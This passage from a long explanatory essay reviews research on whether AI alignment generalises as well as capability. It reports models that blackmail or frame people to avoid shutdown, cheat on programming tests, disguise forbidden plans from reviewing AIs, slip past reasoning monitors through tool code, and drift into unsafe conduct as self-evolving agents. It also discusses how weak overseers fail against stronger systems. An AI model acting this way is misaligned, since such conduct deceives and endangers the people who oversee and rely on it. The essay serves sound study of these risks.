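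A pessimist can take this result as a sign that alignment is fragile. Developers put a great deal of effort into making GPT-4o behave well, and training on a few thousand examples on one topic undid part of that work while the model went on answering coherently. An optimist can infer that the model has connected many kinds of bad conduct, since they changed together, and that a little training in the other direction might improve them all. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study that gives this view some support. In that study, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the coding examples were insecure, and a small amount of harmless training afterwards, even on a different subject, notably reduced it.

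The original experiment can't show which of these views is right. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the test questions even before it was trained on secure code, so that training could not have reduced the number, however widely its effects spread.

Emergent misalignment also differs from the failure in CoinRun, where the agent competently pursued the wrong goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse harmful behaviour that serves no particular goal. For example, a model may praise dictators in one answer and recommend something dangerous in the next. The finding therefore supports the claim that conduct can change in ways developers don't expect more strongly than the claim that capable systems will competently pursue the wrong goal.

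More capable models seem to be more susceptible. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the weaker GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and other researchers found that the rate rose with size in two of three families of open models. This may be because more capable models draw broader lessons from their training. If so, good training might also have broader effects on them.

### When cheating spreads

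Developers reward models for passing tests, and models sometimes find ways to cheat, so a product could learn to cheat in training even though nobody would train it on insecure code on purpose. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied the effects of such cheating in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests.

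Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With the last, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but the wider misalignment disappeared. This matches the result of training on insecure code that the user had asked for. In both cases, the behaviour had narrower effects when the context made it legitimate.

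Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. In one version, they described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four still learned to use them under most training settings. Misalignment beyond the cheating was much less consistent. In the worst runs of this version, its rate averaged 4% to 6.4% across the tests.

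In another version, the models learned about the cheats from invented articles and blog posts before reinforcement learning. Two runs of the smallest model, which differed only in their random starting point, then framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials on one test. Their averages across all the tests were 12.8% and 10%. Two of the models never learned to cheat in this version. When the researchers accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model cheated but became less misaligned than before.

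Some of the misalignment may not have come from cheating. In two of the four models, it rose after training on the invented articles, before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where the cheats didn't work. Golechha and colleagues confirm that models readily learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded, but leave uncertain how often this worsens their other behaviour.

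### How far the damage reaches

The effects of bad training may spread widely but unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. They then gave the models 822 everyday requests that could be answered harmfully. The answers tended to be more harmful when the request was closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance from the training data and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

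The form of the data mattered as well as its content. Li and colleagues rewrote the bad medical advice as computer code and the insecure code as advice. When the content was the same, examples written as code led to roughly half as much misalignment as examples written as advice, probably because the test questions were also requests for advice or opinions.

Li and colleagues tested other researchers' suggestion that this kind of training switches a model to an evil character by comparing fine-tuned models with models they had instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave harmful answers whether or not a request resembled the training data (the average correlation was −0.08). The fine-tuned models' harmful answers depended more on that resemblance, so those models had learned something narrower than a new character.

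Li and colleagues took a model that had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. When they removed the pattern of activations associated with its own misalignment, the rate fell to 1.3%. When they removed the pattern they had found in a version trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. This is a problem for the optimistic idea that a single mechanism controls good and bad conduct, because researchers who found that mechanism in one model should be able to use it in another.

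These results all come from models that learned by imitating examples. Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily and which produced the cheating in Anthropic's experiment. They also used another model to score how harmful the answers were, and its scores correlated only moderately with people's (0.6).

If bad behaviour fades as situations become less like the training data, a narrow mistake in training is less dangerous than the first results suggested. But good behaviour may fade in the same way, which would make a system least reliable in the unfamiliar situations where Yudkowsky and Soares expect trouble. This would support their claim only if skills faded more slowly than good behaviour, and neither fine-tuning study measured how far skills generalised.

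### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Developers cannot train a model on every temptation it might face, so they need its good conduct to carry over to situations they did not foresee. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe attempts to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to do this. They measured its average rate of misconduct across three such tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

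| Further training given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of such examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The first set of examples helped only a little, even though they closely resembled the tests and the AI behaved well in every one. Examples that included good reasons worked far better. The most surprising result is in the last row, because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice in a conversation, whereas in the tests the model has tools and must decide what to do itself. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit its constitution,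 the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

Training on scenarios like the tests lowered the rate of misconduct on those tests but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Soares predicts this kind of false reassurance. Training on the advice data gave better results on an older version of the audit, so the experiments also include a case where good conduct extended beyond the training examples.

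Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on documents also cut its blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The documents were texts about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, none of them written with the tests in mind. Reinforcement learning afterwards did not undo such gains.

In a smaller experiment, Anthropic trained two models on separate documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then trained both on identical examples of those preferences. Each model then applied the values in its own document to subjects such as art and transport. The examples alone did not determine what the models would learn, just as the levels in CoinRun did not determine whether the agent would pursue the coin. But here the developers could determine it by stating the reasons in words, which is possible only with a system that understands them.

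OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well, a second on the same number about AI systems that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the first copy did best and the second did worst. In more realistic conversations, those two did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. In tests of agents, all three had about the same average score.

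The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so the results don't contradict each other. OpenAI used only fictional scenarios from one existing collection, and its researchers suggest that other material, such as explanations of a model's rules, might do better. Kutasov and colleagues used such material. They tested their own company's methods on its own models, and outside researchers have yet to show that training on reasons works as well elsewhere.

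In the OpenAI experiment's conversation tests, the model's conduct improved during reinforcement learning on every test except the one about blackmail, although the training rewarded only correct answers. This fits poorly with the pessimists' view, since Bushnaq's argument suggests that such training should either have no tendency to favour good values or select against them. The tests may have missed a change in the model's goals, but there is no sign in the results that gaining skill made its conduct worse.

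In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that a small open model that usually refused harmful requests refused them much less reliably in unfamiliar combinations of circumstances. They take this as evidence that safety training generalises less broadly than ability, though they tested one model on only 70 requests.

### Why did the models resort to blackmail?

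An agent may misbehave in a test because its good conduct failed to carry over from training, because training rewarded the misconduct, or because the test was set up in a way that invited it. Only the first is a failure of alignment to generalise.

Kutasov and colleagues think the first explanation is largely right for Claude 4. Nearly all of its training in harmless conduct consisted of conversations without tools. They argue that when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves. As evidence, they report that adding tools to some of the training conversations substantially reduced misconduct in the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use for the users' requests.

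The success of a remedy does not prove what caused the problem. There is better evidence against the second explanation, that reinforcement learning rewarded the misconduct. If it had, the rate of misconduct should have risen during training, but it fell. The second explanation is more convincing for the open models that Golechha and colleagues trained, which used forbidden cheats because the cheats earned reward. The same may be true of o3, the OpenAI model that METR caught cheating. Such a model has learned what its training rewarded, so its developers need to fix the reward first.

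The third explanation also has some support. The blackmail tests use fictional scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated them as the opening of a dramatic story, then continued it as science fiction would. The model misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The rates may therefore be a poor guide to how often Claude would blackmail anyone in real work. An agent with real tools could still do real damage while following a script from fiction. The effect of the name is also consistent with the first explanation, since a model whose good conduct depends on being called Claude has not learned to behave well in general.

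### Capability and alignment across models

If alignment were simply a by-product of capability, the most capable models would also be the best aligned. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) compared capability and alignment in 14 models, defining alignment narrowly as an assistant's ability to work out what a user wants from a vague request. For example, a simulated user who wants a toy excavator might begin by asking for something to keep a child busy. The assistant asks questions until it decides it knows enough, then ranks 15 possible tasks. It scores 1 if it puts the right task first, about 0.86 if third, and 0 if last.

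All 14 models were about equally good at shopping when the request was precise, scoring between 81% and 88%. When it was vague, their average ranking scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. The models differed more in ability on professional and command-line tasks. Ability explained 43% of the differences in ranking scores on the professional tasks and 50% on the command-line tasks, and something unrelated to ability explained another 39% on each. Models that were good at identifying the task in one field also tended to be good at it in the others.

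A model that misunderstands a vague request may still be willing to help, so these scores measure something closer to value knowledge than to goals. They are still relevant to whether judging is easier than steering. In a small study with five products, people identified the right one 48% of the time, and the typical model about 25%. When the models instead read the conversations people had conducted, their typical score rose to 49.5%. As Millidge would expect, the models could recognise what a user wanted once they had the evidence, but were poor at asking the questions that would have produced it.

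Dai and colleagues found that more capable models tend to understand their users better, but that capability leaves much of the difference between models unexplained. Their 14 models come from several companies and differ in many ways besides capability, so the comparison cannot show how a single system's alignment would change as it became more capable.

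## Does alignment survive self-improvement?

Comparing models from different companies can't show what happens to one system's goals as its abilities grow. Soares expects much of that growth to happen outside ordinary training, where developers' feedback no longer shapes the system. A system could help improve itself in several ways, which differ in what could change its goals and who could notice the change.

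| How the system improves | Example | What could change its goals | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns while running | An assistant keeps notes on what worked and consults them later | Lessons that favour finishing the task over doing it properly, or new options that nobody foresaw | Users and developers, if they read the notes or watch the work |
| It trains on its own outputs | A model invents programming problems and trains on its solutions | Small changes to its weights (its adjustable numbers) that nobody chose individually | Developers, if they test each version |
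| It builds its successor | An AI designs the training of the next model | Mistakes or sabotage in the training it designs | Developers, and any older AI systems they still trust |

These routes can overlap. An assistant's notes, for instance, may end up in the training data for its next version.

### Learning without teachers

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that the dispute depends on autonomous learning, in which a system produces ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without outside teachers. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. The chess program AlphaZero also improved without teachers, by playing against itself, but its programmers had given it a simulator that reliably determined who had won.

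AI systems can learn formal mathematics in a similar way, because software called a proof assistant can check every proof. No such software exists for law, military strategy or running a business. People make progress in these fields partly by sensing whether an idea fits with everything else they know, and this sense improves with practice. Byrnes thinks an AI with the same sense could go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge in any field.

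Pope has suggested that an AI could progress very fast by collecting new data much faster than human scientists do. If data were the main limit, overseers could estimate how much an AI had learned by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes rejects this, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement, and published papers contain a great deal of evidence that nobody has analysed well. An AI could learn from those papers without doing anything its overseers would think to count.

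Every discovery also gives the system options it didn't have in training. Suppose an AI that runs a shop's advertising works out how to tell from people's purchases that they are lonely. Its training can't have included examples of what to do with this knowledge, because nobody knew the inference was possible. The AI's own learning has caused a distribution shift, even though nobody has moved it to a new setting. It can still use experiments to find out which of its beliefs are false, but not to learn which uses of the discovery its developers would accept.

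Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models did not learn autonomously to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake during a conversation, but the correction didn't last. Researchers have since tested agents that store lessons from their work and reuse them, which is at least a simple form of autonomous learning.

### Supervision and autonomy

Byrnes attributes part of the disagreement to different expectations about how people will use and supervise AI. If people understand each new option an AI discovers and tell it what they want, its alignment can keep up with its abilities, as the optimists expect. If the AI acts on thousands of discoveries before anyone reviews them, its goals have to stay aligned without human correction, and the pessimists' worries apply.

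Byrnes doubts that people will stay as involved in every step as optimists might hope. He was happy with how people used AI when he wrote, because they still did most of the selecting and building themselves. If AI tools make alignment researchers 50% more productive, the researchers can still supply the judgement. But he thinks a tenfold gain would require AI that learns autonomously, the kind of AI the research is supposed to make safe.

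Another hope is that good motives will survive. An AI that works on protein design might try to make discoveries only about proteins, and never look for new ways to satisfy whatever else it wants. Byrnes asks how developers would ensure this, but he considers this approach neither safe by default nor doomed. He also thinks obedience would not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he thinks the risks far outweigh the benefits. To argue against this research, an AI would need good judgement that it had not learned from the preferences of the people in charge. This objection is about what people should want from AI, so it could be right even if obedience generalised perfectly.

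Developers might also do better than Ev, Byrnes's imaginary designer, who gave people a set of drives and then left. They could choose a concept the AI has already learned and try to make it the AI's permanent goal. Byrnes grants that this isn't certain to fail, but the goal would have to survive unlimited rounds of discovery and reflection, and he knows of no precedent for that. A commenter pointed out that language models receive far more detailed guidance than Ev's drives, including court judgments, philosophy books and written rules of conduct. Byrnes replied that nobody has tested this guidance on a system that learns autonomously, so good behaviour in current models can't settle the question.

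He also mentions a possibility he calls a cop-out. Developers could give AI systems social and moral drives like people's, then accept whatever the systems come to value, much as each generation entrusts the future to the next. The developers would no longer need to predict the result, but they would give up on alignment in the sense of an AI that does what its developers intend.

### Does research require an AI to question its goals?

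Soares doubts that good motives would survive even in an AI built only to do research. He debated this with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who published a summary in 2023 as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. They considered a training method that Karnofsky had chosen because it seemed unusually safe. Developers would start with a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3, assumed to be able to solve the alignment problem mostly by itself. They would then use about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to train it to do exactly what an alignment researcher named Alice would do.

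Both men thought a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe, because she wouldn't do anything as obviously unacceptable as releasing a bioweapon. They also agreed that rewarding an AI for achieving impressive results by any means would be more dangerous. That would push it to gain resources and avoid shutdown, while its overseers could penalise only the misconduct they noticed.

Soares expects even the imitation to go wrong. When Alice's work goes beyond anything people have done before, she has to ask what she is trying to achieve and why, so a model that predicts her well must learn to ask such questions too. Once the model is working alone, the questions could change its goals, much as a person might decide that she never really cared about X, only about Y.

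He thinks the model would learn Alice's decency less reliably than her methods. Its training text is full of people overcoming obstacles and gaining useful knowledge, but has fewer examples that show what someone would refuse to do. If Alice never kills anyone for money, she may be decent, or she may have terrible goals and realise that murder is a poor way to achieve them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so training doesn't force the model to learn the right one.

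Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. Karnofsky thought the outcome it described was possible but much less likely, at least for some training methods. He argued that an imitator would copy Alice's restraint along with her skill, and that ten rounds of reinforcement learning would give developers few chances to reward the wrong thing. If this method had at least a 20% chance of working, he thought, more realistic methods might also succeed through luck. If it had a 10% chance or less, he thought developers would need a major advance, such as much better tools for understanding networks.

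A commenter on the discussion described how questioning goals could do harm. Suppose developers ask an AI to work out how to make AI systems corrigible, and it finds that the problem as stated has no solution. If it habitually asks why it wanted something and how else it could get it, it will start to look for loopholes, and it is especially likely to find them where its goal differs from the one its developers intended. The commenter still gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because they thought the hard part of research is finding useful ideas among a vast number of possibilities, and dropping wrong ones is comparatively quick.

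Neither side had experimental evidence. Developers now use far more than ten rounds of reinforcement learning, and they often reward results, so current training is closer to the kind that both men considered dangerous. But in the OpenAI experiment on training with fictional scenarios, the model's conduct mostly improved while it learned from rewards for correct answers.

### Would an AI protect its own goals?

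An agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose an AI wants to cure people and expects to cure 1,000 if it stays as it is, but only 200 if it comes to care about its owner's share price instead. The change would be a mistake by its current standard, so it has a reason to resist it and to build successors that share its goal. If developers align such an AI once, it will help keep itself aligned. But if they give it the wrong goal, it has the same reason to protect that goal, and perhaps to hide it.

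This reasoning assumes that the agent's goals are settled. An AI might instead have conflicting desires, as people do, and Bushnaq's argument suggests that it could resolve them in a way its developers didn't intend. Even an AI with settled goals might fail to pass them on if it couldn't predict how training would shape its successor's goals.

In a discussion among alignment researchers in late 2025, one participant expected language models to accept correction if developers trained them to, because the models reason like people rather than like ideal planners. A researcher at Anthropic agreed that this was broadly true of current models. However, the researcher worried about future training on long tasks that directly reward gaining power and resources, because any model that scored well on such tasks would have to pursue power and resources.

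### Agents that learn from their own work

Several teams have let agents improve themselves and tested how the agents' conduct changed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that kept notes, reorganised the steps of their work, made new tools or retrained themselves. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful requests. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, built an assistant with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. After some ordinary tasks, the assistant could revise its instructions, memory or tools, and it was then given new tasks in which its new habits might do harm.

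| What the agent could change | Measure | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on its own programming work (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The sequence of steps in its programming work (Shao and colleagues) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Stored experience, GPT-4o using websites (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
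| Stored experience, Claude 4.5 Sonnet using websites (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmful requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Instructions, memory or tools, three newer models (Das and colleagues) | Unsafe behaviour in all the tasks tried | 24.3% | 32.2% |

In all these cases the model's weights stayed the same. The agents behaved differently because of what they had written down or how they had arranged their work. To check that the content of the notes was responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful requests, compared with 51% when it had the experience it had gathered while working. They argue that successful work teaches an agent how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. None of the seven models they tested returned to its original level of safety as it gained more experience.

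Some of this was a gain in skill rather than a change in willingness. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where experience had made Claude behave unsafely in a simulated household. In 39% of them, the experience had mainly helped Claude format its commands correctly, so Claude might have been just as willing before but unable to complete the task.

The assistant experiment comes closest to comparing capability with alignment directly, because Das and colleagues measured both. In the task sequences they selected, agents that revised themselves completed 47.2% of the later tasks, while fixed copies completed 35.7%. The revised agents also behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, and the fixed copies in none. But the researchers had searched for sequences with that contrast, so these figures exaggerate the difference. The table uses every version of the tasks they tried, though the search also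 influenced which versions were created.

These results support the pessimists' prediction that skill can grow while conduct gets worse. However, most of the failures look like carelessness or misplaced helpfulness, such as a tool that removed private details only when asked. They don't show an agent pursuing a goal of its own across many situations.

The remedies worked only partly. Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals, which helped their agents but also made them refuse harmless requests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read one model's written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (71%) and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. When the agent had revised its tools, the monitor caught only about 55%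 of the harmful outputs, because the fault could be in a tool's code and never appear in the reasoning.

Damage is harder to undo when a model has retrained itself than when an agent has only written notes, which developers can delete. Shao and colleagues found that models training on problems they had invented became gradually less safe, even when the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before it trained itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a possible explanation. The changes that make a model safe may lie along only a few of the many directions in which its weights can move, so further training easily disrupts them. If so, this is one reason alignment might decline faster than skill when a model keeps updating itself.

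*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) goes further and claims that safety will inevitably erode in a closed group of AI agents with no outside feedback. Its records include agents that first refused dangerous instructions and later agreed to them as "hypothetical analysis". The paper argues for inevitability by analogy with entropy, the tendency of isolated physical systems towards disorder. That analogy is weak support for a claim about goals, but the records fit Byrnes's view that a lack of supervision strengthens the pessimists' case.

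### Small errors over many generations

If each AI helps to build the next, small risks of failure could add up. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of being as well aligned as the one before. The chance that alignment survives n generations is then 0.99^n, which is 82% after 20 generations and 37% after 100.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent. But the 1% might represent doubt about whether the training method works at all. If the method either always works or never does, the chance that alignment survives 100 generations is still 99%. The problem might also get harder as systems become more capable. If the chance of failure starts at 1% and doubles with each generation, the chance that alignment survives six generations is 49%.

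The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a failure. If each misaligned generation has a 50% chance of an aligned successor because people find and fix the problem, the chance that a given generation is aligned eventually settles at about 98%. But a misaligned AI that helps to design its successor might interfere with the repair. Developers can rely on correction only if they can check for misalignment in a way that the AI cannot corrupt.

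### Can weaker systems supervise stronger ones?

In the 2025 discussion, the participant who expected language models to accept correction also compared the optimistic plan to mathematical induction. People start with an AI they trust, and it helps them align a slightly more capable one, which helps with the next. For most of its training, the new system is less capable than its overseer, so developers can instil good values early and try to preserve them.

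*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often such a chain would succeed against a system trying to defeat its overseer. The paper describes oversight as a game and gives AI systems Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. For systems 400 points apart in general ability, the estimated chances of successful oversight were as follows:

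| Game | Chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden killers | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. These figures are discouraging for anyone who hopes to control a hostile AI with a much weaker one, and they suggest that the plan's steps should be small. They are weaker evidence about whether a trusted AI can train good goals into a successor that isn't yet resisting, which the plan requires at each step.

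### AI systems that do alignment research

Researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators have tried part of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training). For each problem, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They shared results in a forum and worked for up to 48 hours. On all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

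Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, allowing up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people submitted one, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

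These agents produced ideas, selected among them and built on one another's successes, so they were learning autonomously in something like Byrnes's sense. But they relied on tests chosen by people to judge which ideas were good. They would have had no basis for selection if a failure was too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for it.

In a smaller experiment, a weaker system, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some training in good conduct. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is the most direct evidence for the plan. However, the two systems were close in general ability (156 and 158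 on an index of AI capabilities), Sonnet had been optimising for the audit score itself, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent more determined to score well could behave worse. They also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get, while some alignment failures may appear only in tasks that last for days. This is close to Yudkowsky's argument that experience of the world corrects mistaken beliefs more readily than wrong goals.

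*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains how such a programme could fail even if alignment were solvable and no AI sabotaged the work. Much alignment research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check. AIs doing this research could make the same mistakes repeatedly and produce convincing work that neither they nor people recognised as wrong. Developers would then trust the next system because they believed they had aligned it. Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could measure, so their experiments don't rule this out.

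The Anthropic researcher in the 2025 discussion thought that current models were quite well aligned but that alignment would probably get substantially harder. Their main concern was that models might sabotage safety research. A misaligned model that couldn't take over the world itself could make a more capable successor share its goals and leave the takeover to that successor. The researcher still thought it quite plausible that alignment would work out. They also said that Anthropic still relied heavily on people to catch alignment problems, and that developers who detect misalignment don't necessarily know how to fix it.

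### Gradual and sudden change

Whether overseers can keep up depends partly on how fast the gap between successive systems grows, and the participants in that discussion disagreed about this. If the longest task an AI can do doubles with each generation, from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8, the gap between neighbours grows from 1 hour to 4, but each system can still do tasks only twice as long as the one before. The Anthropic researcher emphasised the growing difference. Another researcher replied that ratings based on tests had risen in a roughly straight line, so the gap might be constant. Neither measure shows directly how hard it is for one generation to supervise the next.

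A commenter on Byrnes's essay also expected gradual progress, because making models more accurate takes enormous amounts of computing power. By one estimate, the computing power needed for pretraining rises with the 20th power of accuracy, so doubling accuracy would take about a million times as much. If each model is only slightly better than the last, methods that worked on one should mostly work on the next.

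Byrnes replied that he meant a different kind of improvement, in which an AI that learned autonomously could change its abilities and its situation without a larger network or a new design. People have similarly gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons with brains that have hardly changed in 100,000 years. He expects AI systems to take more than a single training run to become able to learn autonomously, perhaps a couple of years, but he also expects people to waste that time.

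An AI's conduct can change quickly even when its abilities grow slowly. Shao and colleagues followed a customer service agent through 100 rounds of simulated work. Its behaviour was stable at first, but between rounds 50 and 60 it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earned high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed, although the underlying model had not changed.

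## What would count as evidence?

Researchers need a common scale to compare how far capability and alignment generalise, but no natural one exists. A capability score counts the tasks a system completes, while an alignment score counts the tasks in which it acts as people intend. Ten points on one need not matter as much as ten points on the other.

### Comparing skill and conduct after the same shift

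One candidate is the share of its performance that a system retains in a new setting. Researchers would measure the system's skill and conduct there, then divide each score by the matching score from the training setting. In an invented example, an assistant trained on office work starts to run a laboratory.

| | Office | Laboratory | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 90% | 72% | 80% |
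| Tasks in which it acts as intended | 98% | 88% | 90% |

By this measure, alignment has generalised further. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also divides the fall in a score by the original score.

Other reasonable scales reverse the ranking. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) uses the logarithm of the odds, which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. In the example, the odds that the assistant completes a task fall from 9:1 to about 2.6:1, a factor of 3.5. The odds that it acts as intended fall from 49:1 to about 7.3:1, a factor of 6.7, so on this scale skill has generalised further.

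The result also depends on how the assistant would have behaved without alignment training. Most tasks give it no reason to misbehave, so an untrained version might act as intended in 80% of them in both settings. In that case, training would have added 18 points in the office but only 8 in the laboratory, so 44% of its effect would have carried over. If the untrained version could complete no tasks, the share of skill that carried over would still be 80%.

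The danger lies in tasks where a system is capable but doesn't behave as people intend, and none of these scales measures that. If skill and conduct are unrelated, the assistant is both capable and misbehaving in 1.8% of office tasks and 8.6% of laboratory tasks. But the true laboratory figure could be as low as zero, if the assistant misbehaves only where it is incompetent, or as high as 12%, if it misbehaves only where it is competent. Researchers therefore have to score skill and conduct on the same tasks, because separate averages can't show how often competence and misbehaviour occur together.

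Severity matters even more. Suppose an ordinary failure of either kind does 1 unit of harm, but in the laboratory one in every hundred conduct failures is a catastrophe that does 1,000 units. Failures of skill then do an average of 0.28 units of harm per task, and failures of conduct do about 1.32. An assistant that retained only half of its good conduct, but whose failures were all ordinary, would do less harm (0.51 units per task). If nobody survives the catastrophe, no finite value for its harm is right, and the average is of little use.

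Rare catastrophes are also hard to find by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million tests without a failure.

### Can anyone test the claim before it matters?

In his essay on the sharp left turn, Soares anticipates the objection that he would keep believing alignment is hard whatever the evidence. He says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. He can't specify these thresholds and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them. A full superintelligence that had not taken the turn would convince him, but too late to be useful. He adds that people have already seen most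 of the evidence he expects to give advance warning.

The first of these is a fair test, but nobody knows how to run it yet. The second can't count as evidence against him until someone specifies a capability threshold. AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote that in 2022, but his essay gives no way to tell whether they have passed such a threshold.

Byrnes is more specific in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, where he identifies the turn with the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning. On this definition, the good conduct of today's systems doesn't test the pessimists' argument, because those systems can't learn in this way. But the definition also makes the claim easier to test later, since researchers can check whether a system learns autonomously and then see what happens to its conduct.

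Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object to this kind of argument as Yudkowsky and Soares make it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book for a general audience. They say the theory should have to predict something about earlier systems before we believe it, and call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it can't. They don't ask for a demonstration with an unfriendly superintelligence, which would be unreasonable. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, an AI start-up, so they have a commercial interest in the answer, but their demand is normal in science.

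Yudkowsky and Soares do offer six cases from existing systems as evidence in their book's online appendix, including a Claude model that blackmailed people in tests, another Claude model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and a version of ChatGPT that became extremely sycophantic after an update. They say these cases fit their theory that AI systems acquire alien drives, and don't fit the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and flattery are distinctly human, and that such behaviour is rare among the millions of conversations people have with AI every day.

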